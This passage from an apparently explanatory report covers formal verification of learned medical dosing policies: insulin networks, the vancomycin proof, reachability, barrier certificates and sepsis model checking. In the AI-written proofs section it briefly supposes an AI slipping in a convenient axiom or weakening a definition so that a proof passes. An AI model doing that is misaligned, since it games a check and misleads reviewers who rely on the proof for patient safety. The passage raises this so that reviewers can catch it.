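If the maximum is zero or less, no increase of up to 0.1 units can raise the prediction. Larger increases consist of several such steps, so the result covers them too. Region X allowed glucose from 40 to 400 mg/dL, with changes of at most 25 mg/dL between readings. The tested dose could be up to 5 units and the other doses up to 0.1 units. A mixed-integer solver found the maximum for each of the seven insulin positions.

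| Model | Typical error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | Can more insulin raise the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 46 | 63% | Yes |
| Split network | 47 | 62% | Yes |
| Split network with restricted weights | 46 | 61% | No |
| "Glucose stays as it is" | 56 | 58% | No |

The error is the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. Both unrestricted networks failed badly. In the worst cases, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised predicted glucose by almost 25 mg/dL, which the accuracy figures did not show.

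The solver's first counterexample was not very convincing, because its glucose readings jumped between 176 and 151 mg/dL, which real readings seldom do. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 10,800 glucose sequences from the patients' own records, varying only the insulin. The violations were nearly as large. In one recorded sequence, glucose drifted from 81 down to 72 and then dropped to 43. The split network predicted that glucose would be 181 an hour later if the patient had received 0.21 units of insulin 15 minutes before the last reading, and 208 if the dose had been 0.31 units. A controller that relied on this prediction could give more insulin to a patient who already has dangerously low glucose.

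The last reading in that sequence fell by 29 mg/dL in five minutes, more than the 25 mg/dL that the first test allowed, so a proof over the first region would not have covered this input, which came from a real sensor.

The violations were smallest for glucose above 180 and larger in the normal and low ranges, where extra insulin is more dangerous. Almost half of the training readings were above 180, and only 6% were below 70. Patients also most often take insulin without eating when their glucose is high, so insulin's effect is clearest in those readings.

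To repair this, every weight from an insulin input to the first layer of the third network had to be zero or negative, and every later weight on that path had to be zero or positive. More insulin can then only lower the first-layer units or leave them unchanged, and the later layers cannot reverse this effect. After each training step, the program set any weight with the wrong sign to zero. The typical error did not increase, but the share of predictions within 20% fell by one or two percentage points.

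That is a small drawback, but the property is also weak. A model that always predicts unchanged glucose passes the test, because it ignores insulin. Kushner and colleagues report that the restricted network's predictions changed less in response to insulin than those of the other two. If the network underestimates insulin's effect, a controller that uses it may give too much insulin. A developer would need a second requirement, that an extra unit lowers predicted glucose by at least some minimum amount, and that minimum has to be based on the individual patient.

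Such comparisons became easier to run in 2026, when a new version of the competition's standard file format made it possible to express a property that involves two copies of one network. That year's competition included 50 tasks of this type on the aircraft networks. A developer could now write the insulin test once and give it to several verifiers.

### Policies that are easy to verify

The restricted network's design rules out this error, and the solver only confirmed it. A developer can apply the same idea to a whole policy by choosing a form that is easy to check. The usual choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a dose.

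Suppose a decision tree gives no insulin when glucose is below 140 and 1 unit when it is from 140 to 180. Above 180, it gives 3 units if less than 1 unit is still active, and none otherwise. Each of the tree's four endpoints, or leaves, covers a box of glucose and active-insulin values. To check the rule "never give more than 2 units when 0.5 units or more are active", a program compares each box with the rule. Only the 3-unit leaf breaks it, when glucose is above 180 and active insulin is at least 0.5 but less than 1. This is the complete unsafe region, and lowering the active-insulin threshold from 1 to 0.5 removes it. A neural network would probably need retraining to fix the same fault, which could introduce new faults elsewhere.

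Good decision trees are hard to train directly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* introduces VIPER, an algorithm that first trains a neural policy and then teaches a tree to imitate it. VIPER uses the neural policy's estimates of each action's long-term value to identify where a wrong choice would have serious consequences. The resulting trees performed as well as the original networks on three small control tasks. The paper proves that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart.

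Larger problems often need an ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many trees. Checking an ensemble is harder because the verifier has to consider combinations of leaves, whose number can again grow exponentially. Still, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues found in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* that ensembles performed similarly to the neural policies they had learned from and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. Their test problems included transporting aircraft parts at Airbus and a small robot, but no medical task.

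Trees suit treatments with few options, such as the fluid and vasopressor levels in the sepsis policies. Clinicians can also read a small tree and object to it. For insulin, a drawback is that the dose jumps from one leaf to the next. In the tree above, a reading of 181 instead of 179 can triple the dose, although no sensor is accurate enough to distinguish the two.

### Wrong and manipulated readings

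A proof about a network applies to the number the network receives. Suppose the sensor shows 200 mg/dL when the patient's glucose is 160. The small policy then gives 4.0 units, and the proof that it never exceeds 4.2 still holds. It would have given 2.0 units if the sensor had shown 160. If each unit eventually lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, 2 units would bring the patient to 80, and the extra 2 would lower it by another 80, causing severe hypoglycaemia.

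The standard way to cover sensor error is to enlarge X so that it includes every reading the sensor might give. For a ceiling on the dose this achieves little, because 4.0 units is an acceptable dose for some readings. The requirement has to compare the dose for the reading r with the dose for the true glucose G:

$f(r) - f(G) \le m \quad \text{whenever } |r - G| \le b$

Here b is the largest sensor error and m is the largest excess dose that clinicians will accept. The check again compares two copies of the network. For the small policy, the worst excess is 0.05b units, capped at 4 units. A sensor error of 15 mg/dL can add 0.75 units, and an error of 40 mg/dL can add 2 units.

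When the network receives several readings, the shape of the region also matters. A miscalibrated sensor shifts all the readings together, while random noise shifts each one separately. Allowing every reading to be wrong by 15 mg/dL in either direction covers both, but it also allows zigzags of 30 mg/dL between neighbouring readings, which the verifier may return as counterexamples. Limiting the change between readings removes these zigzags, but a limit that is too strict also removes real events such as the fall from 72 to 43.

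A proof over a bounded region also covers some tampering. It holds whatever the source of the error, so it still applies when an attacker who knows the network picks the worst possible error, provided the error stays within b. Random-noise tests and bounds on the probability of an unsafe dose do not give this assurance, because an attacker does not choose readings at random.

But an attacker or a failing sensor can exceed b. Then the only protection comes from limits that don't depend on the glucose reading, such as the 4-unit maximum or a cap on active insulin computed from the pump's own record. These limits reduce the harm from a wrong dose but don't correct it, and the cap on active insulin would fail if the record of past doses were false.

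The other defences are outside the network. Authenticating the sensor's messages can reveal changes made on the way to the pump, but not a faulty sensor. A check for sudden jumps misses a slow drift. A separate blood measurement can catch both faults, but only when someone takes it. A safety case should state the assumed value of b, give evidence for it from the sensor's error records, and specify what the pump does when a reading looks implausible.

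### Safe doses that add up to harm

Even with a perfect sensor, the small policy would be dangerous in a pump that decides every five minutes. Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL. The policy gives 4.0 units, which is within the limit. The insulin has barely begun to act by the next two readings, which are still about 200 mg/dL, so the policy gives another 4.0 units each time. After ten minutes the patient has received 12 units. At 40 mg/dL per unit, that is enough to lower glucose by 480 mg/dL, more than twice the starting level.

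The verifier's result was correct, since all three readings were in X and all three doses were outside Y. The policy has no input for active insulin, and a property of single decisions cannot express this flaw. Marzari and colleagues add that small errors can accumulate over a long period even if the policy is robust at every step. For example, a sensor that reads 40 too high for an hour can add 2 units at each of twelve decisions. Ruling out such sequences requires a proof that covers repeated doses and includes a model of how the patient responds.

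## Proving that repeated dosing stays safe over time

A proof that repeated dosing is safe has to account for the whole closed loop, in which the policy gives a dose, the patient model computes the next state, and the policy doses again. Software can compute every state the loop may enter over a fixed period, such as a night. To cover any length of time, a developer instead looks for an invariant, a condition that every step preserves.

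### Reachable sets

The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from given starting states. If π is the policy and f the patient model, one step of the loop is

$g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$

For nonlinear models and neural policies, reachable sets generally cannot be computed exactly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the usual substitute. The verifier computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain every possible next state, then starts the next step from that set. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe in the model over the period checked. If one does, either the policy can reach that unsafe state in the model or the state is one of the extra ones that the method added.

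The extra states can multiply quickly. Suppose, as before, that each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, that half of the active insulin e acts in each step, and that the patient does not eat. A cautious policy gives whatever dose would bring glucose G to 120, after subtracting the insulin still active:

$a = \max\left(0,\; \frac{G-120}{40} - e\right)$

Glucose starts between 160 and 200 with no active insulin. The last column shows what happens if the software stores glucose and active insulin as two separate ranges.

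| Steps | True range of glucose | Range computed from separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160–200 | 160–200 |
| 1 | 140–160 | 120–180 |
| 2 | 130–140 | 80–170 |
| 3 | 125–130 | 40–165 |

In this model glucose always approaches 120 from above, so hypoglycaemia is impossible. Yet after three steps the computed range extends down to 40, because using separate intervals for glucose and dose allows the lowest glucose to be combined with the largest dose. The policy gives that dose only when glucose is highest. Interval bounds on a single network lose information in the same way, but in a closed loop the error from each step also carries over to the next.

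Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces and using a Taylor model both help. A Taylor model expresses the current state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small error interval, so it preserves much of the link between glucose and insulin.

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019), in *Verisig*, extended this kind of analysis to neural controllers. They used networks whose units compute the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that solves a simple differential equation. This let them write the network as differential equations and add it to the patient or vehicle model, so that existing software can analyze both together. They verified one network that drives an underpowered car up a hill and another that steers a small drone past obstacles. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods of this type often had large over-approximation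 errors. According to Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, current reachability tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. For a pump that sets its dose every five minutes, a few hundred steps cover about a day.

### A proof for one night of insulin

*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) is the most detailed reachability study of insulin dosing, but it analyses a hand-written rule rather than a learned policy. The rule switches the pump between five fixed insulin rates. The pump moves to a higher rate when the sensor reading rises to 80, 120, 180 or 300 mg/dL, and to a lower rate when it falls to 75, 115, 175 or 295 mg/dL. The researchers proposed the rule as a test for verification tools, not for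 clinical use.

The patient model is a simplified version of the Dalla Man model, the equations behind the UVA/Padova simulator. The simplified version has up to nine state variables. The patient starts with glucose between 120 and 160 mg/dL, eats 50 to 90 g of carbohydrate, and then eats nothing for 720 minutes. The sensor may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction, in any pattern. The controller makes a decision every five minutes, for a total of 144.

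When the possible readings lie on both sides of a threshold, as they do at many of those decisions, the software splits the set and follows each part with its own insulin rate. Splitting in two at every decision could produce 2¹⁴⁴ sequences, so the researchers merge all parts that reach the same moment into one box. This kept each run under six minutes, but a box discards the link between glucose and insulin, as in the small example above.

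| Requirement | Lower insulin rates | Higher insulin rates |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose never below 70 | Proved | Proved |
| Glucose never above 300 | Not proved | Proved |
| Glucose between 70 and 180 in the last two hours | Not proved | Not proved |

With the lower rates, the computed set included glucose above 300, but no simulation went that high. The alarm may therefore be false.

The positive results cover infinitely many combinations of meal size, starting glucose and sensor error, which no number of simulations could do. However, they cover only one set of patient parameters, with no exercise or manual injections. To make the meal easier to handle, the researchers also replaced the Dalla Man equations for it with a piecewise formula that can be off by about 0.03 units per gram of carbohydrate. They call the difference tiny, but the formula peaks at only about 0.10. They could have added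 an error interval to cover the difference but chose not to, arguing that the original equations only approximate laboratory data. That is a reasonable view of the physiology, but it means the theorem holds only for the simplified meal.

### Reachable sets from patients' own records

A proof for one set of textbook parameters may not apply to anyone in particular. In 2018, Kushner, Bortz and colleagues, in *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis*, fitted models to records from a home trial with 50 patients and about 40 nights each. Their models predict a range of glucose values instead of one value. For one patient's first night, the one-hour model was

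$G_{t+60} \in 0.62\,G_t + 0.58\,G_{t-60} - 16.08\,I_{t-60} + [-28.2,\; 27.8]$

where I is the active insulin in units and the time is in minutes. If glucose is 120 now and was 120 an hour ago, with 1.5 units active at that time, the model predicts between 92 and 148. The researchers combined several such models with different time lags and kept only the values that all of them allowed.

The researchers tested a published controller that underlies the first commercial hybrid closed-loop system and, again, is not learned. It computes the dose from the distance between glucose and its target, the accumulated past distance, and the current rate of change. They wrote five hours of treatment as a single optimisation problem and used a solver to find the lowest and highest possible glucose. Keeping all the steps in one problem preserves the links between glucose and insulin and prevents surplus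 from building up from step to step.

With the standard tuning rule, the analysis ruled out high glucose for 38 of the 44 patients, but ruled out hypoglycaemia for only 2. The researchers then derived a new rule that also uses HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months. Under this rule, 82% of patients stayed within the bounds.

The analysis looks for the worst case, however improbable, so it does not show that the original controller endangers 42 patients in 44. Kushner and colleagues also note that commercial devices probably contain extra safeguards, such as a shut-off when the device predicts low glucose. But the analysis can also understate the risk. The models' ranges contained only about 95% of the actual readings, and the rest fell outside what the analysis treats as possible. The researchers had also excluded nights on which a patient needed carbohydrate to treat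 hypoglycaemia. The study is most useful for comparing tunings for the same person, and much less useful as a guarantee of safety.

### Falsification

When a reachability tool flags a possible violation, the developer has to check whether it can actually happen. Falsification searches simulations for an actual violation. An optimiser varies the meal times, meal sizes and sensor errors to reduce the temporal-logic margin described earlier. If the margin falls below zero, the developer has a complete scenario to study. If the search finds nothing, the policy may still be unsafe.

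Falsification needs no simplified equations and can run the controller's real software. In *Model-Based In-Silico Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms*, Sankaranarayanan, Cameron and colleagues applied it to a system that stops the insulin pump when it predicts low glucose. They found scenarios in which the system resumed insulin while the patient was hypoglycaemic, and others in which it suspended insulin while glucose was high. Chen and colleagues explain that certain patterns of sensor error misled the system's forecast, and that the next step was to check whether such patterns occur in practice.

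The same group had earlier tested about six requirements on a controller of the type that Kushner and colleagues analysed. Their search found violations of three requirements but none of three others, which concerned prolonged low or high glucose. This is encouraging but weaker than the insulin proof above, which ruled out glucose below 70 for every case in its scenario.

For a learned policy, it makes sense to try falsification before attempting a proof. An optimiser can find a counterexample overnight, which saves weeks of trying to prove a false claim.

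### Invariants and barrier certificates

A reachable set has to be computed step by step, so the proof ends where the computation ends. An invariant avoids this. The shield described earlier used the condition G − 40e ≥ 70. If the pump gives nothing, the next glucose value is G − 20e and the next amount of active insulin is 0.5e, so

$(G - 20e) - 40\,(0.5e) = G - 40e$

The quantity does not change. If every new dose also leaves it at 70 or more, glucose can never fall below 70 in this model, however many steps there are, so the proof only has to cover one step.

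A barrier certificate expresses the same idea with a function B of the state. B is zero or less in all starting states and positive in all unsafe states, and no step can take it from zero or less to a positive value. Here, B = 70 − G + 40e meets these conditions. For complicated models, software searches for a suitable B, typically a polynomial.

Random disturbances call for a weaker version, because an unlucky sequence could push almost any system over the line. B must then never be negative. Let γ be its largest value in the starting states, λ its smallest value in the unsafe states, and c the most that it can rise in one step on average. Then

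$P(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{\gamma + cT}{\lambda}$

An annual competition for verification software tests this method on a three-variable model of a patient under anaesthesia who receives drug from a machine and from a doctor. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) report that one tool found a barrier certificate for the model in under two seconds, with 95% confidence that the patient stays within the safe region. However, the printed constants (γ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, c = 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ and λ = 2.0 × 10⁻⁴) give a failure probability of up to 6.8% for T = 10, so the confidence should be about 93%.

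A larger problem is that this run set both drug inputs to zero, so it provides no evidence about a dosing policy. It shows only that the patient's state will probably stay in range for a short while without either drug.

Another tool in the same competition did choose doses. It divided the safe region into 4,800 cells, allowed three dose levels, and computed a guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten steps from each cell. The best cell reached 99.98%, but the mean was only 34.31%. Abate and colleagues also report a mean gap of 65.69 percentage points between the guaranteed and the highest possible probability, so the true mean could lie anywhere from 34.31% to 100%. The low guarantee may reflect the coarse grid more than any danger from the controller.

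### The vancomycin proof

The vancomycin study is the clearest example of an invariant for a neural treatment policy. Sirman and colleagues wanted to prove that the drug's concentration stays below a limit, C_safe, after any number of doses. Their controller is a small network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and five inputs: concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has roughly 9,000 parameters, but the simulation that supplied its training examples made only about 2,400 decisions, 48 for each of 50 patients.

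The patient model treats the body as a single volume V. A swallowed dose D enters the blood at rate k_a and leaves it at rate k_e. After time t, the dose contributes

$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$

The concentration rises while absorption is faster than elimination, reaches a peak, and then falls. At the peak the slope is zero, which means that

$k_e\,e^{-k_e t} = k_a\,e^{-k_a t}, \qquad t^* = \frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a-k_e}$

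The left-hand equation allows $e^{-k_a t^*}$ to be replaced by $(k_e/k_a)\,e^{-k_e t^*}$. The bracket in the first formula then becomes $e^{-k_e t^*}(k_a-k_e)/k_a$, most terms cancel, and the peak is

$C_{peak} = \frac{D}{V}\,e^{-k_e t^*} = \frac{D}{V}\left(\frac{k_a}{k_e}\right)^{-k_e/(k_a-k_e)}$

If the concentration is c when the network chooses a dose D, the dose is safe provided that

$c + \frac{D}{V}\left(\frac{k_a}{k_e}\right)^{-k_e/(k_a-k_e)} \le C_{safe}$

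For a given patient, only c and D vary, so the condition is linear and an ordinary network verifier can check it for every combination of inputs in the chosen ranges. The solver Marabou performed this check.

A proof in the Rocq proof assistant then covers repeated doses by induction on the number of doses. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit up to the next dose. The doses are at least t* apart, so every earlier dose has passed its peak and its contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak. The condition keeps the sum of that peak and what remains of the earlier doses within the limit, so the concentration stays within it until the following dose, when the same argument applies.

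A worked case shows the size of the numbers. Take k_a = 1.0 and k_e = 0.1 per hour, V = 50 L, a limit of 20 mg/L and a current concentration of 5. The peak comes after 2.6 hours, well within a 12-hour interval, and the factor in the condition is 0.774. The largest safe dose is

$D = \frac{(20-5)\times 50}{0.774} \approx 969 \text{ mg}$

The condition is slightly cautious because it treats the existing 5 mg/L as constant, even though the body is clearing it. The true peak after this dose is 18.9 mg/L.

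### Where the vancomycin proof stops

The proof applies to a patient whose V, k_a and k_e match the values entered. The table shows the effect of the same 969 mg in patients who differ from the assumption in one respect.

| Patient | Peak according to the condition | True peak in the model |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| V is 35 L instead of 50 | 26.4 | 25.3 |
| k_e is 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 21.5 | 20.8 |

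An error in volume matters most because it scales the dose's whole effect. Slower elimination matters less here because the controller measures the concentration again before the next dose. But elimination is the value most likely to change during treatment, because vancomycin can injure the kidneys that remove it.

A developer could cover both patients by entering the smallest plausible volume and the slowest plausible elimination. The largest dose then drops from 969 to 615 mg, and the concentration in the patient whose actual volume is 50 L peaks at no more than 14.5. That dose is safe but may be too low to treat the infection. Measurement error needs a similar allowance. If the assay shows 5 when the true concentration is 7, the permitted dose can raise the upper bound on concentration to 22.

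The theorem also doesn't fully account for drug already in the body at the start. Its total includes only the doses the controller has given, and the starting concentration affects only the choice of the first dose. Suppose the patient in the worked case starts at 15 mg/L and the controller always gives the largest dose allowed. The first dose is 323 mg. Twelve hours later, that dose contributes 2.2 mg/L and the original drug another 4.5 mg/L. In the formal model the network receives only the 2.2, so its next dose may add up to 17.8 mg/L at its peak. The theorem's total stays at 20 mg/L, but the patient's real concentration reaches about 23 mg/L. A controller that measured the full concentration would avoid this, and adding what remains of the starting drug to the total should repair the theorem without changing the argument.

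The guarantee covers any number of doses, but it also requires the patient's readings to stay within the verified input ranges. Marabou checked the network for white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. Healthy adults usually have between about 4,000 and 11,000, so a patient whose infection clears may well leave the verified range. The simulation doesn't show this because it forces temperature and cell count to stay within preset limits.

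Doses near the limit also need a special rule. At exactly C_safe the only safe dose is zero, but because of how Marabou handles inequalities, the researchers had to require a strictly positive output. So they proved that within 1% of the limit, the network's dose is below a tiny threshold. They count any dose below that threshold as zero, and a real pump would have to do the same.

The written explanation contains a sign error. The exponentials in the condition are irrational, so the software needs rational bounds for them, and the direction of each bound depends on the signs of two terms. Sirman and colleagues write that both terms are negative when k_e is smaller than k_a, but they are positive in that case and negative when k_e is larger. Following the text would give a peak that is too low. The code in the appendix uses the correct directions, so it is the better starting point for readers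 who want to know what was proved.

Daggitt and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, print the file that states the network's properties in Rocq. It contains nine axioms, which are statements that Rocq accepts without proof. Six are simple facts about the parameters, such as the volume being positive. The other three are Marabou's results about the network. The file uses k_a = 4.5, k_e = 3.5, a volume of 10, a limit of 30 and a dosing interval of 2, without units. With these values, less than 1% of a dose's peak concentration remains when the next dose is due. The Rocq argument also works for other values, but this network check concerns a patient in whom the drug hardly accumulates, which is the easiest case for repeated dosing.

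### Oral doses and intravenous treatment

The absorption formula describes a swallowed drug, but hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. The capsule label reproduced in NDC List's *FDA Label for Vancomycin Hydrochloride* restricts capsules to two bowel infections and warns that they are not effective for other infections. One is diarrhoea caused by *Clostridioides difficile*, which MSD Manuals also give as the use of oral vancomycin. In these patients the drug works inside the gut, so its concentration in the blood matters little.

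A rapid injection is the limiting case of very fast absorption. It raises the factor in the condition from 0.774 to 1, which lowers the largest safe dose in the worked case from 969 to 750 mg. A network that had passed the oral check could inject 969 mg, which would raise the concentration to 24.4. Changing the condition to c + D/V ≤ C_safe corrects this and simplifies the proof.

The single volume is harder to repair. In people with normal kidneys who received repeated one-hour infusions of 1 g of vancomycin, Pfizer's *clinical pharmacology* page gives mean concentrations of 63 mg/L at the end of the infusion, 23 mg/L two hours after it and 8 mg/L eleven hours after it. The concentration falls by about 40% an hour at first and by about 11% an hour later, as the drug spreads from the blood into other tissues. A one-compartment model cannot reproduce both rates because it loses the same percentage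 every hour. A ceiling of 20 mg/L at all times, as in the worked case, would also forbid an ordinary dose. The clinical target is an exposure over 24 hours, which a proof about peaks does not address.

Sirman and colleagues say they chose simple equations to keep the proof manageable, and they expect the method to work for any oral drug once the constants are changed. This seems right for a drug that the gut absorbs well and that follows one-compartment behaviour. For vancomycin, the study demonstrates a method of proof but does not support treating a patient.

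### A guarantee for a range of patients

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) address unknown parameters in *Glycemic Safety Tube*. They use the Bergman model, which has three variables: glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed action of insulin on glucose. They prove that their controller keeps glucose within a chosen range for all time, for every patient whose parameters lie within stated bounds and for any unannounced meal up to a maximum rate. The controller is a set of formulas, written by hand, that compute how much insulin action the current glucose level requires, then how much insulin in the blood would produce that action, and finally the pump rate.

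The theorem depends on six inequalities. One of them concerns the moment when glucose is at its lower limit and the controller wants no more insulin action. Some action, r, may still remain, and the body's own tendency to return to its basal glucose level has to outweigh it. With a lower limit of 70 mg/dL, the inequality becomes

$S_G\,(G_b - 70) > 70\,r$

where G_b is the basal level and S_G measures the strength of the tendency. With the average value of 0.028 per minute and a basal level of 110, r has to stay below 0.016 per minute. For a patient with a basal level of 70, the left side is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, whatever the settings.

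The measurements are a weak point too. The sensor measures only glucose, so a Kalman filter, a standard statistical estimator, infers the other two variables. Singh and colleagues treat three standard deviations of its error as a hard bound. Even if the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them exceed that bound. With a reading every five minutes, that is nearly one violation a day for each variable, while the theorem assumes that none ever occurs. A violation does not necessarily harm the patient, but the filter cannot support a guarantee "for all time."

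### From a proved envelope to a network

Sirman and colleagues built their invariant from the drug equations. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a safety proof that already exists. Their method, VerSAILLE, takes a control envelope, a rule that permits several actions in each state, together with a proof in KeYmaera X that every permitted action is safe. ModelPlex turns the envelope into a test for single actions, which Fulton and Platzer ran during use. VerSAILLE instead asks a network verifier to prove, before use, that

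$\text{invariant}(x) \rightarrow \text{permitted}(x, \pi(x)) \quad \text{for every state } x$

If this holds, the monitor would never have to intervene, and the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time passes to the network.

The small insulin policy from the previous section met its limit of 4.2 units per dose but could still give 12 units in ten minutes. The invariant G − 40e ≥ 70 permits a dose of at most (G − 70)/40 − e. At a glucose of 200 with no active insulin, that is 3.25 units, but the policy gives 4, so the verifier would return this state as a counterexample at the first decision. Lowering the doses would not solve the problem, because for every glucose level the invariant includes a state with so much active insulin that only a zero dose is allowed. A policy that does not receive active insulin as an input can therefore pass only by never giving insulin.

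This example is linear, but many physical envelopes contain products and squares, which most network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues developed a second tool, Mosaic, that breaks such formulas into linear pieces without losing soundness or completeness. They applied the method to cruise control, steering, and a system that prevents aircraft collisions. For aircraft, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and mapped all the unsafe regions in others. A developer can use such a map to retrain the network in those regions or hand those states to a fallback controller. No medical example exists yet. The main obstacle is probably that someone would have to construct an envelope for each drug, whereas engineers have already published many proved envelopes for vehicles and aircraft.

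The vancomycin work improves on VerSAILLE by removing a manual step. Daggitt and colleagues point out that VerSAILLE's two proofs are in separate programs and that the researchers joined them on paper. A mistake in copying the property from one program to the other would go unnoticed. The vancomycin team wrote the property once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for both Marabou and Rocq. The result still depends on Vehicle's translation being correct, but new projects don't have to copy the property by hand.

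### AI-written proofs

The work required has been a major obstacle to proofs of this kind. The Rocq proof for vancomycin is about 1,200 lines long and contains roughly 860 proof commands, which draw on about 200 items from existing libraries. The team also had to add missing mathematics to one library, including a result about the slope of the larger of two functions. Sirman and colleagues expect that the time required will deter companies that are not obliged to prove a safety property.

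AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs much harder than this one. Rocq checks every step the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, and rejects any that are wrong. A team that modeled only one compartment and oral doses to save effort could now ask an AI for a proof with two compartments and an hour-long infusion, and for a new proof whenever the dosing interval or the drug changes. AI can also suggest invariants, since a bad suggestion only leads to a failed proof. Finding the invariant is often the hardest part.

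Reviewers still have to decide whether the theorem is the right one to prove. Rocq accepted a total that omits the starting concentration, because the statement is true as written. It would also accept a proof that uses an oral formula for an intravenous drug. An AI under pressure to finish may also add a convenient axiom or weaken a definition until the proof succeeds. Reviewers can skip most of the 1,200 lines, but they have to read the definitions, the final statement and the complete list of axioms, and at least one of them should know how hospitals give the drug.

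## Computing outcome probabilities on a model estimated from patient records

The insulin and vancomycin proofs rely on equations for how a drug moves through the body. Researchers who train sepsis policies mostly work without such equations and instead estimate a table of transition probabilities by counting what happened to past patients. In probabilistic model checking, software uses this table to compute how likely a patient is to survive under a given policy, though it can't prove that the patient will survive.

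### Solving for a probability

An MDP leaves the choice of treatment open. Once a policy specifies the treatment for every state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a table that gives, for each state, the probabilities of the possible next states.

Gross illustrates this with a toy model of two treatments, here called X and Y. After X, 30% of patients recover at once and 70% stay ill. After Y, 40% stay ill and 60% die. Of those who stay ill, 80% survive. Survival under X is therefore

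$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86$

and under Y it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Real patients can improve, relapse and improve again, so a program can't list every possible course. It writes one equation per state instead:

$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\; p(s')$

Let p(s) be the probability that a patient in state s eventually survives, with p = 1 for patients who have survived and p = 0 for those who have died. Suppose that in each step an ill patient stays ill with probability 0.5, recovers with probability 0.4 and dies with probability 0.1. Then for an ill patient p = 0.5p + 0.4, which gives p = 0.8. This includes recoveries after any number of steps.

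Small changes to the calculation give other probabilities. To find the best or worst result that any policy could achieve, the program uses the treatment with the highest or lowest value in each state and repeats the calculation until the values converge. To find the probability of surviving without ever entering severe organ failure, it sets p to 0 in every state with severe organ failure.

Errors in the table's probabilities carry over into the computed answer. If the 0.8 was estimated from 50 patients, 40 of whom survived, its 95% interval is about 0.67 to 0.89. The probability of survival under X then has an interval of about 0.77 to 0.92, even if the 0.7 is known exactly.

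### The ICU-Sepsis benchmark

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built the table that Gross analysed. It comes from the MIMIC-III records of about 17,000 sepsis patients from 2001 to 2012. They cut each stay into four-hour blocks, described each block by 47 measurements and used a clustering program to sort the blocks into 713 groups. Each group is a state, and three more states for the end of treatment bring the total to 716. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible treatments.

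Each transition probability is a ratio of counts:

$P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)}$

C(s,a) is the number of times clinicians gave treatment a in state s, and C(s,a,s′) is the number of times state s′ came next. The ratio C(s,a,s′)/C(s,a) estimates the probability that s′ comes next, but it is unreliable for the many treatments that are rare in a given state. Choudhary and colleagues used it only for treatments that occurred more than 20 times in that state. They gave any rarer treatment the average of the probabilities for the more common ones.

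Because of this substitution, a policy that picks treatments at random achieves 78% survival in the finished model, the same as the clinicians' estimated policy. This does not show that random dosing is harmless, because when the random policy picks a reckless dose, the model returns the average result of ordinary doses. Choudhary and colleagues made the substitution to avoid inventing outcomes for treatments with too little data, and they warn against using the benchmark to guide medical practice.

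The best possible policy achieves 88% in the model. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 5, the value used for the AI Clinician, raises this to 96%, compared with 77% for the actual patients. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the optimiser exploited rare treatments that were followed by recovery only by chance. Choosing the highest estimate tends to select overestimates. The higher threshold reduces this problem, but 17 good outcomes in 21 uses still give a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.92.

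### The COOL-MC study

The tool COOL-MC trains policies and passes them to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Gross first used it without a particular policy, to find the limits of what treatment could achieve in the benchmark. Adding a starting state that distributes patients as in the admissions data brought the model to 717 states. In the table, "high" means the top quarter of values in the model and "low" means the bottom quarter. SOFA is the organ-failure score.

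| Event | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest probability under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever having high SOFA | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| High SOFA and high lactate together | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Low blood pressure at some point | 0.5274 | Not reported |
| High SOFA at some point | 0.4428 | Not reported |
| Death without ever having high SOFA | 0.0504 | Not reported |

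The 0.5274 for low blood pressure includes patients who arrive with it. The 0.0504 for death without organ failure may not reflect good treatment, because a policy can also lower this figure by causing organ failure in patients before they die. The lowest survival, 0.633, is not a worst case for real patients, because the model contains no outcomes for rare doses, which may be the most dangerous.

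Gross then trained a neural network with four layers of 512 units to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed for the model. PPO, the standard RL algorithm used in the insulin studies, refined the network over 25,000 simulated patients. During this stage, a shield replaced every proposed treatment that was not optimal in the model with a randomly chosen optimal one.

Finally, COOL-MC built the Markov chain for the trained network and computed a survival probability of 0.8751, equal to the best possible. It also described how the policy gets there:

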